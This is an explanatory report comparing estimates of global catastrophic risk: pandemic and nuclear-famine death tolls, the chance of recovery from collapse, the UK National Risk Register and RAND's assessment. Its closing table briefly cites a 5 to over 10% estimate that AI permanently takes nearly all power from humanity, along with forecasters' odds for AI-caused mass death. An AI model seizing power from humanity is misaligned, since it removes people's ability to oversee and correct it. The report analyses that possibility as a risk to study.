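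The thresholds also use different ratios of financial loss to deaths. The ratio is $20 million per death in California's threshold, $1 million in Cernev's and $100,000 in the one from Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study. A cyberattack that destroys wealth but kills few people therefore reaches the Delphi study's threshold far more easily than Cernev's.

### From a first shock to a breakdown

The total harm from a catastrophe depends on three things. The first is what the event destroys directly, such as the people and buildings in a bombed city. The second is how far the harm then spreads through food, power, trade and government. In a national power cut, for example, water, sewage, fuel and communications soon fail too, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The third is how fully and how quickly the survivors recover.

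Whether a shock leads to societal breakdown depends on its size and on society's breaking point, the smallest shock that would bring the system down. Nobody knows where that point is. Suppose that a nuclear war would have a 40% chance of killing at least 10% of humanity, a 15% chance of killing at least 30%, and a 4% chance of killing at least 60%. An assessor who thinks that the breaking point is equally likely to be at 10%, 30% or 60% should average the three:

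(40% + 15% + 4%) / 3 = 20%

If the war has an annual probability of 0.5%, the annual probability of a breakdown is 0.1%. Two people who agree completely about the war could still differ tenfold on the probability of a breakdown if one puts the breaking point at 10% and the other at 60%.

A single breaking point is a simplification because, as Baum points out, several events can combine to pass a threshold that none would reach alone. A country that could get through a pandemic or a month without electricity might not get through both at once. Deaths are also an incomplete measure of the shock, since an event that killed few people could still stop a society from functioning. Willis and colleagues therefore add damage to ecosystems, disruption of the economy and government, and the loss of basic human capabilities.

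### Deaths in a pandemic

The simplest estimate of a pandemic's death toll multiplies the population by the share who fall ill and the share of the ill who die. Natural outbreaks provide values for both. The UK government plans for a new disease that makes up to half the population ill. If half of 8 billion people fell ill and 0.5% of them died, the toll would be 20 million. A death rate of 10%, roughly the rate among known SARS cases in 2003, would bring the toll to 400 million, and a rate of 50%, as among confirmed cases of H5N1 bird flu, would bring it to 2 billion.

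The two higher death tolls are probably too high for a natural virus. Health services miss mild cases more often than severe ones, which inflates the recorded death rate, and people take more precautions against a disease they know to be deadly. We can't tell from natural outbreaks whether an engineered virus could reach those tolls.

Marani and colleagues' curve for whole epidemics gives a second estimate. The 1918 influenza killed some 50 million of the 1.8 billion people then alive, or 2.8%. To kill 10%, an epidemic of the same length would have to be 3.6 times as intense, and therefore 2.5 times as rare on their curve. They expect an epidemic like that of 1918 once in 400 years, so one that killed a tenth of humanity would occur about once in 1,000 years, a 7% chance by 2100. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance at about 1%. The curve doesn't account for modern medicine,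 which probably explains part of the difference.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and cause a "nuclear winter". In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the resulting famine. They used a climate model to simulate the effects of soot from six wars of different sizes. They then used crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have and how many people it could not feed.

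| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five wars are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between Russia and the United States and its allies. The famine would kill 9 to 18 times as many people as the bombs. The smallest war would leave about 4% of the 6.7 billion people in the study without food, and the second smallest 14%, so of these two, only the second would pass the tournament's 10% threshold.

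These figures assume that all international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country feeds as many people as it can on a survival ration. If people instead ate all the animal feed, wasted no food at home and shared food equally around the world, everyone could survive even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The same war could cause 2.5 billion famine deaths or almost none, depending on how people and governments respond.

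Scientists also disagree about how much soot would form and spread. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia and colleagues' results with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and milder effects. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, also describes the field as divided. The effects depend largely on how high the smoke rises, because rain and other processes soon clear it from the lower atmosphere, but it can last for years in the stratosphere.

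The US Congress requested the National Academies' review *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the famine, and that the fires and the human response are especially poorly understood. Past city fires may be a bad guide because building materials have changed. If five steps in such a chain were each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 32.

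The committee also thought a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in Xia and colleagues' largest war. Xia and colleagues also modeled a war between India and Pakistan with 500 weapons, but common estimates put the two countries' combined total at about 350 in 2025. These objections weaken the case for the highest estimated death tolls, but they don't show that a smaller war would be harmless to other countries.

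A later paper, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), still uses the range of 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough food. The range covers the results of different wars, and Xia and colleagues did not estimate how likely each war is, so it is not a credible interval. The 2026 paper also estimates that damage to the ozone layer could cause more than 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer, and describes the toll from explosions and famine as much larger and more uncertain.

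### Evidence on recovery

A societal breakdown becomes an existential catastrophe only if it leads to extinction or people never recover. If the annual probability of a breakdown is 0.1% and the chance of no recovery is 1%, the annual existential risk is 0.001%. If the chance of no recovery is 50%, the annual risk is 0.05%. The estimate can therefore vary fiftyfold depending on the chance of no recovery, for which there is hardly any evidence.

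Willis and colleagues have medium confidence in what is known about recovery from catastrophes, because people have lived through some, but low confidence in what is known about recovery from the collapse of civilisation. Low confidence does not mean that recovery is unlikely, and they note that some scholars think humanity could recover.

Societies have sometimes survived the loss of much of their population. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people around 1350, yet kingdoms, towns and the Church survived. But recovery can be very slow. England's population did not regain its earlier level until the seventeenth century. Rome had perhaps a million people in the second century and did not reach a million again until the 1930s.

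These cases are a doubtful reference class for a worldwide breakdown today. Most medieval Europeans lived by farming, but few people in rich countries could now feed themselves without fuel, machinery and shops. Past collapses were also regional, whereas a global one would leave no intact neighbour to help. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half lasted another thousand years, and its scholars preserved much of the older learning.

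Modern societies also have resources that earlier ones lacked. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that if all farming stopped, the United States could probably build enough factories for other kinds of food before its reserves ran out, even with no warning and with stocks at their yearly low. That would require construction firms, power plants and government to keep working, so the finding is more relevant to whether a food shock would cause a breakdown than to whether a society could recover from one. The study chose the United States as one of the best-placed countries, so other countries might not manage it.

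### The UK's National Risk Register

Governments have to compare dangers despite these gaps. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of a classified assessment, covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites. For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after setting aside highly unlikely ones. They score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and plot it on the same chart as the others.

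For floods, accidents and other unintended events, UK officials estimate the chance that the scenario happens within five years. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and ability against the target's vulnerability, and estimate the chance within two years because such threats change faster. The government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes the likelihood scores as comparable, but the same score means a higher annual chance for an attack. A score of 4 means a 5% to 25% chance over the full period, which is about 1% to 6% a year for an accident and 2.5% to 13% a year for an attack.

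Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services. The scale has no separate levels for global catastrophes. In the 2023 edition, the top score began at 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. A disaster that killed 2,000 people could therefore get the same score as one that killed 20 million.

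Scoring also concentrates on harm within the UK, according to the 2023 methodology. On the 2026 chart, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies is in the same box as heatwaves and river floods, with a likelihood of 1% to 5% and the second-highest impact level. Even the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modelled would leave 255 million people without food, most of them outside the UK.

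Other dangers don't appear on the chart. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, along with climate change and drug-resistant infections, and assesses it separately. Officials still consider how AI might worsen events on the chart, for example by speeding up cyberattacks. The government also keeps some sensitive risks secret. Older guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) allowed officials to leave out a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it, or if its chance of happening within one to two years was below 1 in 100,000. (The guidance also gives this limit as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million.) Both rules could exclude the events that matter most for global catastrophe.

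This kind of chart suits its main purpose of helping hospitals, councils and companies prepare for emergencies. It is less useful for estimating total risk, because it shows a single scenario for each danger instead of the full curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

### RAND's comparison of six threats

RAND's assessment for the US government had a wider scope because Congress had asked about threats to human civilisation. Willis and colleagues estimated likelihood only "where feasible", which in practice meant for natural hazards and part of climate change. They estimated that a super-eruption occurs about once every 15,000 years, and that the chance of warming by more than 4°C is below 1%. They expect an asteroid about 30 metres across to strike every 100 years, one of 300 metres every 100,000 years, and one of 3 km every 10 million years.

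Even these figures may be wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a rate of one impact every 6 million years for asteroids at least 5 km across. Larger asteroids can't strike more often than the wider group that includes them, so the two sources can't both be right.

Willis and colleagues gave no probability of their own for nuclear war, pandemics or AI. They did describe consequences, such as hundreds of millions of direct deaths in a nuclear war and economic losses of hundreds of trillions of dollars. The assessment therefore shows how bad a nuclear war could be, but readers can't calculate expected deaths from it.

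Baum's reply partly supports their choice. He argues that a probability matters only when it could change a decision, and that an action that reduces a risk without any downside is worth taking regardless of the risk's size. But most actions have downsides, so Beard and colleagues' point about setting priorities still holds.

### Natural and human-made risks side by side

The table collects estimates for natural and human-made risks, with the size of event that each one covers.

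| Event and its size | Probability | Period | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 140 metres hits the Earth | 0.009% | One year | Telescope surveys and simulation | *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* |
| Super-eruption | 0.007% | One year | Geological record | Willis and colleagues |
| Human extinction from any natural cause | Probably below 0.001% | One year | Length of human survival | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |
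| Natural epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | 0.25% | One year | Curve fitted to past epidemics | Marani and colleagues |
| Pandemic that makes up to half of the UK ill | 5% to 25% | Five years | Official assessment | UK government |
| Epidemic started by a lone actor, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | One year | Six multiplied factors | Righetti |
| Nuclear incidents, over 10 million deaths | 5% (experts) | 2024 to 2045 | Survey | Williams, Karger and colleagues |
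| Attack on a payment system, about $2.2 trillion lost | 3% | One year | Insurance scenario | Lloyd's |
| AI takes nearly all power from humanity for good, an existential catastrophe | 5%, later over 10% | To 2070 | Six premises | Carlsmith |
| Over 10% of humanity killed within five years | AI 12%, nuclear war 8%, engineered pathogens 3% (experts) | To 2100 | Forecasting tournament | Forecasting Research Institute |

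The second column is a poor basis for ranking these dangers because its figures cover different periods and different sizes of event. Converting every figure to an annual probability would remove only the differences in period. The UK government's pandemic estimate comes to between 1% and 6% a year, at least four times Marani and colleagues' 0.25%. The two are compatible because the British scenario need not be as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Marani and colleagues expect an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 about every 59 years, or 1.7% a year, which is within the British range.

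The methods also differ. Past cases support the asteroid figure of 0.009% but not Carlsmith's 5%, though the two may look equally solid in a table.

Only the last row compares several human-made dangers at the same threshold and over the same period. Even in that row, the experts ranked AI above nuclear war, while the superforecasters ranked it below.
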